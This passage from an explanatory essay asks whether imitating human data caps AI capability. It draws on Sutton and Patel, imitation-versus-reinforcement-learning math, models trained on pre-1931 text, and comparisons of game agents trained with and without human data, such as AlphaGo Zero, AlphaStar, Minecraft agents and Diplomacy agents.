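The finch shows how Sutton and Patel can each be partly right. A young finch learns what to aim for from its father's song, but has to find the muscle movements by trial and error. Sutton allowed for something similar in babies, who may want to make the same sounds as an adult but have no examples of the movements. So Sutton is right that this isn't supervised learning, in which the learner gets the correct action for each situation. Patel agrees that people don't learn culture by predicting tokens. But Sutton is wrong to conclude that imitation plays almost no part, because without a song to copy the finch would practise the wrong one.

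Whether imitation counts as a basic process is less important. In *When does social learning become cultural learning?* (2017), Heyes distinguishes ordinary social learning from learning that depends on mechanisms specialised for passing on culture, and says that either genes or culture could have specialised them. Heyes has argued elsewhere that children learn to imitate through ordinary association, helped by adults who imitate them. If so, a child starts as Sutton's squirrel-like learner and uses that kind of learning to acquire the ability to copy.

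### Culture first or experience first

Evolution gave our ancestors brains that could learn by trial and error long before they had much culture to pass on. Children partly repeat this order, grasping and babbling for months before their first word. A language model learns from human culture first and by trial and error later. Patel describes this reversal in an October 2025 essay, where he writes that evolution built an agent that can choose to imitate, while developers build a pure imitator and hope that enough reinforcement learning will turn it into a coherent agent with goals.

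The order could matter in two ways. First, a child who has touched a radiator can connect the word "hot" to that experience. Second, a child wants things before learning to copy, so it can choose whom to copy and for what purpose, as the infants with the light seemed to do. A network in pretraining has no such basis for choosing. Developers filter the text, but the network then learns to predict whatever remains, including both careful manuals and confused replies to them.

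Patel thinks the order may not matter, and that human data can be a temporary but necessary step. Patel compares objecting to imitation as a step towards experience to telling someone pasteurising milk not to heat it because they plan to serve it cold.

Songbirds offer some support for Patel. Swamp sparrows memorise songs in their first summer and don't begin to rehearse them until months later, so they too absorb a body of culture before they practise it. But a sparrow starts with a drive to sing and a bias towards its own species' songs. Zebra finches raised in isolation sing abnormal songs. In 2009, Olga Fehér and colleagues had such finches tutor young birds, which then tutored others. Within three or four generations, the songs were close to normal. Each bird had copied its tutor imperfectly, and its inherited biases pulled the errors towards normal song.

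A language model has nothing quite like those biases to correct what it copies. It has to rely on later reward, which must be good enough to expose inherited mistakes. Cassava would be a hard case, because a reward for quick and tasty meals would favour the dangerous shortcut.

### Imitation as one-token reinforcement learning

Patel also argues that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses the next token, and its reward depends on how good the guess was. If the two methods differ only in episode length, moving from one to the other should be a small change.

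The mathematics partly supports this. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model picks a token at random according to its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its average reward is p. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises p fastest, written ∇p, and

∇p = p ∇ln p

Next-token prediction follows ∇ln p, so for any one token it pushes the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but the sizes of the steps differ greatly. When p is 0.001, the average reinforcement learning step is a thousandth as large, and the model gets a reward only once in 1,000 guesses. In prediction, the demonstrator's action is given, so the model learns the right token however unlikely it was to choose it. Patel's equivalence leaves out the search for a good action, which is what makes the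 cold start so hard.

The two methods can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose 60% of people who write "a cup of" continue with "tea" and 40% with "coffee". Prediction gives the lowest average loss when the model learns those same proportions. A model rewarded for matching does best by always choosing "tea", which is right 60% of the time, while choosing in proportion is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Making the reward equal to ln p would remove this difference, but the reward would then depend directly on the model's probabilities, leaving no trial and error.

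A larger difference is that a model's guesses in pretraining don't affect the text it sees next. If the text continues with "tea" and the model's best guess was "coffee", the next sentence is still about tea. Sutton pointed this out when Patel suggested that next-token prediction was a language model's goal. In reinforcement learning, an action affects what the learner sees next and which rewards it can still reach.

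The engineer's log for the campus delivery robot has hardly any images of a hedge straight ahead, because the engineer didn't drive into hedges. If the robot copies the engineer and makes one slightly wrong turn, it may see something the log never covered, which makes another mistake more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a trip of 100 turns, the expected number of bad turns is 0.1 if mistakes don't compound. If they do, the worst-case bound is 0.001 × 100², or 10.

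In reinforcement learning, the robot's own mistakes become part of its training, so it can learn to back away from the hedge. A language model likewise learns from its own mistakes when it practises on long problems. Neither has to start from random behaviour, and a robot that already follows most of the paths will spend much less of its practice time in hedges.

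## The argument that human data sets a ceiling

Copying people gives a learner a better start than acting at random, but it might also limit how capable the learner can become. People who argue this often treat four different limits as one.

| Ceiling | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A perfect imitator does no better than the people it copies | An imitator that outperforms every one of its demonstrators |
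| Judgement | A system rewarded by human raters can't learn strategies that the raters undervalue | A system trained only on ratings that reliably adopts strategies its raters score low and that later prove better |
| Sampling | Trial and error can only reinforce what the starting model sometimes produces | A model that learns to solve problems its starting version would practically never solve, however often it tried |
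| Conceptual | A system inherits a framework from its training data and can't leave it | A system that invents a concept missing from its training data and uses it successfully |

The copying ceiling applies only to imitation, and the judgement ceiling depends on who gives the rewards. A developer can get past the first by adding practice and the second by changing the reward, so Sutton's case against pretraining has to rest on the sampling ceiling or the conceptual ceiling.

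### When an imitator beats its teachers

There is a simple proof of one version of the copying ceiling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a model that perfectly reproduces the mix of answers its demonstrators give. If k demonstrators contribute equally, the model's expected score is

(score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the model can't beat the best demonstrator.

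The proof assumes that the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrators did. A developer can change these frequencies without further training by adjusting a setting called temperature. Each answer's probability is raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier answers, and close to zero the model almost always picks the most common one.

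Suppose each expert answers each question correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, with 5% each. A model that copies this distribution is also right 70% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, to 0.49 for the right answer and 0.0025 for each wrong one, then rescales them to sum to 1, which makes the model right 97% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even though each expert is right only 70% of the time.

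Now suppose the experts agree on every question and are all wrong about 30% of them. The most common answer to those questions is the shared mistake, so the model copies it at any temperature. A low temperature can even make the model less accurate. If 40% of people know the right answer to a question and 60% share one misconception, always picking the most common answer reduces the model's accuracy on that question from 40% to zero.

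Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training small language models on records of games from the website Lichess. The models saw only moves and results, never a board or the rules. One model learned from games by players rated up to 1,000, and two others had limits of 1,300 and 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of roughly 1,500. The model limited to 1,000 was about 450 points above the best players it had learned from, a gap at which the stronger player normally scores more than 90% of the points.

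Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, and by more than five in some. This fits the explanation that weak players mostly make reasonable moves but blunder at different moments, so their blunders cancel out.

The model limited to 1,500 did not exceed that rating. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. The researchers also stress that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no expert could devise.

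So the copying ceiling is false as a general law, but a model is still limited to roughly the pooled knowledge of everyone it copies. Pooling can also combine the knowledge of specialists. If one expert knows medicine, another knows tax law, and each guesses at random outside their own field, the most common answer is right in both fields. For a model trained on a large share of human writing, this limit is well above what any one person knows, but it excludes what nobody knows.

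### What raters cannot recognise

Silver and Sutton apply the phrase "an impenetrable ceiling" only to rewards. They write that when an expert judges an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent usually can't discover strategies that the expert underrates.

For example, an AI agent could be trained to propose bread recipes. Customers would rate the bread from a quick recipe 7 out of 10 and the bread from a slow one 9. An expert who only reads the recipes thinks the long wait is pointless, and gives the quick recipe 8 and the slow one 4. If the base model proposes the slow recipe a fifth of the time and the quick one otherwise, customers would rate its bread 7.4 on average. Reinforcement learning on the expert's scores reduces the slow recipe's share towards zero, so the average customer rating falls towards 7. Rewards from customers who had eaten the bread would increase the slow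 recipe's share instead.

The limit comes from the expert who supplies the reward, not from the agent's starting point. A network that started from random weights would reach the same limit with the same expert, and a pretrained model could pass it if customers supplied the reward instead. The limit also depends on what raters can recognise, which is often more than they can do themselves. Most people would need a while to find the factors of 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check in seconds that 83 × 97 equals 8,051.

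Silver and Sutton still want human judgement to play a part. In one of their examples, a user asks to get fitter, and a neural network turns that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then helps correct the choice of measurements. The user chooses the goal but doesn't have to know in advance which exercise plan will work.

### What the starting model never tries

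A learner that has got past the cold start may still improve only through approaches it already tries, since reward can't reinforce an attempt that never happens. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, but in practice it will almost never produce a sequence with a probability of one in 10^13.

Human data can raise this ceiling or lower it. In the library task, pretraining raised the chance of the right click from 5% to 50%. But the pretrained agent is worse off wherever the usual way of doing things is wrong. Suppose a badly designed page hides the renewal form behind the library's logo, and the pretrained agent clicks a useless "Renew" button 99% of the time. The other 19 options share the remaining 1%, so the agent clicks the logo about 0.05% of the time. An agent clicking at random would choose the logo 5% of the time, nearly 100 times as often.

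The ceiling can also move during training. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the model takes each one once in 1,000 attempts. It will find the whole solution once in a billion attempts. If practice on easier problems that reward each step separately raises each probability to one in ten, the model will find the whole solution once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their starting abilities in this way.

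### Inherited frameworks

More attempts and better rewards might not help a system that can't form the right idea. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with an agent trained to reason from the human thought and expert answers of its time. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things about 5,000 years ago, God 1,000 years ago, Newton's mechanics 300 years ago, and quantum mechanics 50 years ago. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

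The examples differ in how useful they remain. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, and quantum mechanics is still the standard theory of matter, so a framework can be incomplete but very useful. The people who moved beyond these frameworks had also learned them first. Einstein studied Newton's physics and required his own theory of gravity to agree with it where gravity is weak. The thought experiment is a good argument against learning only from text, but a much weaker one against starting with text.

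In 2026 Silver gave a simpler version in which a language model learns from people who all believe the Earth is flat. Without contact with the real world, the model would continue to reproduce that belief.

A model trained only on the writing of people who believed the Earth was flat could discover their mistake if they had recorded the right measurements. Suppose their books record that at noon on midsummer's day the Sun is directly overhead in one town and 7.2 degrees from overhead in a town 800 kilometres to the north. Since 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, a round Earth with a very distant Sun fits these records if it is 40,000 kilometres around. A flat Earth fits them equally well if the Sun is about 6,300 kilometres up. But for a town 4,000 kilometres north of the first, the round Earth predicts an angle of 36 degrees and the flat one about 32. If no traveller had recorded that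 angle, someone would have to go and measure it.

An agent that had learned geometry and geography from those same books would know where to measure. Silver and Sutton propose testing inherited assumptions against reality, which an agent can do without discarding what it learned from human data. The theorem prover AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

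A good prior matters more when learning by trial and error in the real world is dangerous, slow or expensive. At the forum where Silver spoke in 2025, Harris reports, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described the magnets that steer protons around CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A machine could in principle learn to control them by trial and error, but one bad mistake would melt the beam pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, added that even harmless experiments take time and money, whereas moves in a simulated game take almost none of either. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning belongs where a system can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.

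### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

A stronger version of the conceptual ceiling comes from Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a new explanation, as when a plumber sees water on the floor and suspects a cracked pipe. Zahavy then argues from Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity:

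1. Einstein couldn't have deduced the theory's axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts.
2. He couldn't have reached them by induction, because there were too few relevant observations.
3. He must therefore have used abduction, which Einstein himself described as a jump from experience to axioms.
4. Language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction.
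5. So a language model could plausibly work out what follows from Einstein's axioms, but could not invent them.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) adds the case of Max Planck, where observation flatly contradicted the old theory. Classical physics gives every frequency of radiation in a hot oven the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no highest frequency, so the total would be infinite. Planck assumed that energy at frequency ν comes only in lumps of size hν, where h is another constant. The average energy is then

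hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

When hν is ten times kT, this is about 1/2,200 of the classical value. The total energy over all frequencies is therefore finite. Fitting the old theory to more data would never have produced the lumps of energy, because the theory assumed that energy was continuous.

The fourth premise is the weak one. These episodes show what Einstein and Planck had to do, but they don't show that a neural network can't do it. Language models already perform ordinary abduction, for example when a coding agent sees a failed test and guesses the cause. They might lack the ability to propose a hypothesis that breaks the rules of its own field, but we can't tell from history alone whether they do. Zahavy's suggested remedy would also add to pretraining on text rather than replace it, since he wants models that can simulate a physically consistent world.

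Current models often succeed within existing theory, but that doesn't settle whether human data sets a ceiling either. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues built from minor results that physicists had never published. Each problem takes a leading researcher about a day, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. It can't have found those answers online, but minor results seldom require a new framework.

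### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence.

If a model trained only on material up to 1911 came up with general relativity, that would be strong evidence against the conceptual ceiling. But the 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. A complete archive up to that year would include special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and the equivalence principle, the idea that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved space-time, which took Einstein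 until 1915. But Zahavy treats the equivalence principle as the crucial jump, and testing whether a model could make that jump would require a cut-off before Einstein published it in 1907.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, especially when its link to the question is indirect. Disguising the question doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI had to identify which of two candidate theories was the reinterpretation, as relativity was compared with Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%, so much of its apparent insight was hindsight. But it still got relativity right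 every time, even with the names disguised, because it could recognise the formula.

### Models trained only on old text

The cleaner method is to train a model from scratch on old documents. In April 2026, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) followed with TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and compared it with other models on two multiple-choice tests. One test has harder school science questions, the other involves choosing a sensible continuation of a text, and guessing scores about 25% on both.

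| Model | Latest training text | Weights (billions) | Science questions | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Part of the gap between talkie and a matching model trained on modern web pages comes from questions about things that didn't exist when talkie's training text was written. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap roughly halved. Poor transcription also lowers performance. For the same amount of computation, training on old books transcribed by conventional software gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

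The most ambitious attempt at rediscovery so far is Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises the results. Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as the thought experiment about the lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop this further. It mostly failed, often imitating the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

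Talkie could do a little outside its training. Levine and colleagues showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language invented some 60 years after Talkie's training data ends, and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, all with one-line programs or slight changes to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie was learning an unfamiliar system from examples, which is far short of inventing one.

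These failures are weak evidence for a conceptual ceiling, because the models are far behind the frontier. A model that can barely answer school science questions would be unlikely to find general relativity whatever framework it had inherited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would provide a better test, though it would still be several years out of date.

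A success would need careful checking for leaks of modern information. Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, probably from misdated documents or later introductions to old books. Later training can also introduce modern habits. Levine's team used Claude to judge talkie's replies, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after that training. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building every training reply from words in an old source, plus a short list of words such as "the".

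Researchers also check a cut-off by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues found that the historical models assigned lower probability to events after the cut-off, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. But a drop in probability doesn't prove that no later text leaked into the training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Classical Chinese model, reports that the model's probabilities began to fall before its nominal cut-off of 1840, and that they also fell in a model whose training collection included the history used in the test.

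### Invented worlds

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to place AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether they can find simple theories. No book contains these laws, so researchers can test the strongest current models. If AI systems found simple laws in artificial worlds but made no comparable advance in real physics, the reason might be that few simple, testable laws are left to find.

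*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) breaks discovery into four steps and assesses each separately. One step is turning an observed regularity into a rule that someone else can apply, and another is reviewing a theory for mistakes and gaps. A system might do well at one and badly at the other, which a single question about general relativity would not reveal.

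Learning to predict data doesn't guarantee finding the simple law behind them, whether or not the data come from humans. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws, and hoped it would arrive at the law of gravity. It learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. The data came from a simulator, so inherited human ideas probably didn't cause the failure.

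## Game-playing systems trained with and without human data

Games offer the cleanest test for a ceiling, because researchers can train similar systems with and without human games and then have them play each other. The best-known example is Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that early versions of AlphaGo learned to copy the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by self-play (playing against copies of themselves). In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and trained without any human games.

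### How self-play with tree search works

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training cycle with four steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position with 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined. The network estimates that position's value, and the program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path.
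2. The program plays one of the moves that the search visited most.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to each move's share of the visits, and its value closer to the actual result. The cycle then starts again.

At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest total of

Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the network gives it. N is the number of simulations that have tried this move, T is the number that have tried any move from the same position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 16 simulations, A has 15 visits and an average value of 0.1, while B has one visit and a value of 0. A's total is 0.1 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.3, and B's is 0 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.4, so the next simulation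 tries B. If simulations of B keep giving good results, it might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Training would then move the network's probability for B from 0.2 towards 0.75.

The network learns by imitating the program's own search, which plays better than the network alone. As the network improves, the search also improves and gives it something better to copy, whereas a collection of human games stays the same.

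Before training began, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, a way to score finished games, a network suited to grids, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

### AlphaGo against AlphaGo Zero

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, which beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master was a later program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

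Elo ratings measure the difference in strength between the programs. A 200-point lead means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

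AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win is weak evidence about the value of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value networks added roughly another 600. A player with a 1,200-point lead would be expected to win about 999 games in 1,000.

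A fairer comparison used the same network design for two players, one trained to predict moves in human games from an online server and the other trained by self-play. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours, despite being worse at predicting professionals' moves.

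That result shows that practice works better than imitation alone, but not that imitation hurts a system that goes on to practise, because the human-trained player never practised. The match against AlphaGo Master is a closer test, since Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method but started with human games. However, Master also still used handcrafted descriptions of the board and played positions out quickly to the end, so starting with human games may not explain its defeat.

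AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. It found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn this chasing pattern early.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero was slightly better than AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though it didn't use the board's symmetries. It also searched selectively. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined 70 million.

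### AlphaStar in StarCraft II

Human data was far more useful in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, including earlier versions of itself, it was better than 99.8% of them.

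AlphaStar used human data in three ways. Imitation supplied its initial weights. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged it from moving too far from the imitation policy. It also sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player built things. The researchers tested these on a smaller scale, with one map and one match-up:

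| Use of human data | Test rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

A program that does nothing scores 0 on this scale and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418, so the agent trained without human data was worse than an opponent designed for beginners. But reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to the agent that started from human data. Most of the improvement came from continuing to use human data throughout training.

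Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops. Aircraft might work better, but only if the agent builds the right things in the right order and flies the aircraft well. Its first clumsy attempts would lose games, so reinforcement learning would teach it to stop building aircraft. Keeping the agent close to human play makes it continue using such strategies long enough to get better at them.

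These tests stopped after 10^10 steps, so they don't rule out an agent learning the game from scratch. OpenAI Five became superhuman at Dota 2, another complex video game, without human demonstrations. But its designers gave it frequent, hand-designed rewards, so it still depended on their knowledge of the game.

### Minecraft with and without human videos

In Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks, collect materials and make tools. Many videos of the game are available to learn from, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. To get around this, OpenAI paid people to play while software logged their actions, as described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used about 2,000 hours of this play to train one network to infer key presses and mouse movements from video. That network then labelled 70,000 hours of video from the internet,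 and a second network learned from it to predict the player's next action.

OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20. Even with a reward for each item needed along the way, an agent that started from random weights received almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. Getting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that attacks half the time at random would succeed about once in 10^18 attempts.

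An agent that started from the video-trained network learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace, but not to smelt the iron. OpenAI got better results by first training the network further on videos of the early game. The resulting agent found diamonds in almost 20% of games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%.

As in StarCraft, a penalty for moving away from the human policy was essential. Without it, progress stopped after about 100,000 of the 1.3 million games, probably because the agent, while learning to chop wood, forgot later skills that had not yet earned it any reward.

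The following year, an agent called DreamerV3 found diamonds without human data (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). In all ten training runs, it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took nine days on a single GPU. By the end, the agents were getting diamonds in only 0.4% of games.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The agent then practises on short sequences that the model generates. The researchers removed different parts of the training signal on a set of other tasks and found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on predicting rewards. This supports Sutton's point that an agent can learn a great deal from its sensations.

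The environment made the task much easier than OpenAI's, however:

- The agent could craft an item with a single command, without dragging materials around a menu.
- A special setting for breaking blocks meant that it did not have to keep a key pressed for a long time, which removed the 60-action obstacle.
- It received a count of everything it was carrying and a record of which items it had already obtained.
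- It earned one point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with a log.

The last of these depends on people who already know how to get a diamond. OpenAI's agents received similar rewards, but had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The easier environment made a difference, but so did the learning algorithm, since three other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues ran in the same environment never found a diamond.

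Its successor, Dreamer 4, went back to human data. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, with no practice in the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field with later additions, reports that Dreamer 4 learned its world model from 2,500 hours of human play. It learned its policy first by imitation and then by practising inside the model.

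### Learning to play with people

AlphaGo Zero's strange moves were an advantage in Go, but moves that people don't understand can be a serious weakness in games that require cooperation. One such game is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and an army can support another player's attack. Researchers often study a version without conversation, in which players have to show what they intend through their moves.

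An agent called DORA learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play and became superhuman in a two-player version. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that in the full game, one agent trained on human data did very badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA was no better than average against six agents trained on human data. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked well only with others who played the same way.

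Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that more computing power would not fix this. When two players have directly opposed goals and equal starting positions, good self-play methods approach a strategy that won't lose on average against any opponent. With several players who can cooperate, many sets of conventions may work equally well, and nothing in self-play favors the human one. Agents that invented a language through self-play, for example, would almost certainly not arrive at English.

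Their solution was an agent called Diplodocus, which plans by balancing its expected score against its distance from human play. It maximises

expected score − λ × D

where D measures how far its policy is from one that imitates people. A larger λ keeps it closer to them. Suppose people make a standard move 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time, but the unusual one has an expected score 0.05 higher. With λ at 0.1, the best policy chooses the unusual move about 1.6% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses it 60% of the time, and with λ at 0.0001, practically always. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of values for λ, but after the first turn it used 0.0001 for its own moves. It could therefore anticipate human behaviour without having to copy it.

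In a tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six human players. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but both versions scored about twice as high as DORA, averaging 26% and 27% against 13%.

Starting from human play was not enough here either. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an agent that first learned to imitate people and then trained by self-play, with nothing to keep its play close to theirs. Against a mixture of other programs, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. Its moves became less like people's as training continued.

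An experiment with simulated driving suggests that a little human data can be enough. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents from random weights on about 60 years of simulated experience. The simplest version was rewarded for reaching its destination and penalized for collisions or leaving the road. It caused a collision in 2.1% of tests among recorded human traffic. Adding a penalty for driving unlike people, based on 30 minutes of human driving, reduced this to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation system trained on 52 days of driving. But the added penalty also increased how often the agent went off the road, from 0.6% of tests to 1.4%. The recorded cars couldn't react to the agent, so this isn't quite a test of driving with people.

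### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent work doesn't clearly favor training with or without human data. The clearest success without human games is in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture the opponent's general. An earlier agent learned from expert games and reached the top 25. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a new agent from random weights in seven days on four GPUs. It ranked first for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Comparing the two agents doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the new one also had a different network and a simulator thousands of times faster.

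Even with self-play, the new agent needed help to start learning, because random players in Generals.io rarely capture the opponent's general. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the two generals two to six cells apart and increased the distance as the agent improved.

Human games can also help an agent that doesn't imitate them. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proposes starting self-play from positions that people have reached. The agent can then practise in situations it might never reach by chance, and find its own way to play them.

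The benefit of pretraining also depends on how closely the pretraining data matches the new task. *NitroGen* (2026) trained an agent on many video games, then on a small amount of data from a new game, and compared it with a model trained only on the new game. Pretraining helped more with a three-dimensional role-playing game than with a game viewed diagonally from above, probably because the pretraining data contained more games like the role-playing game.

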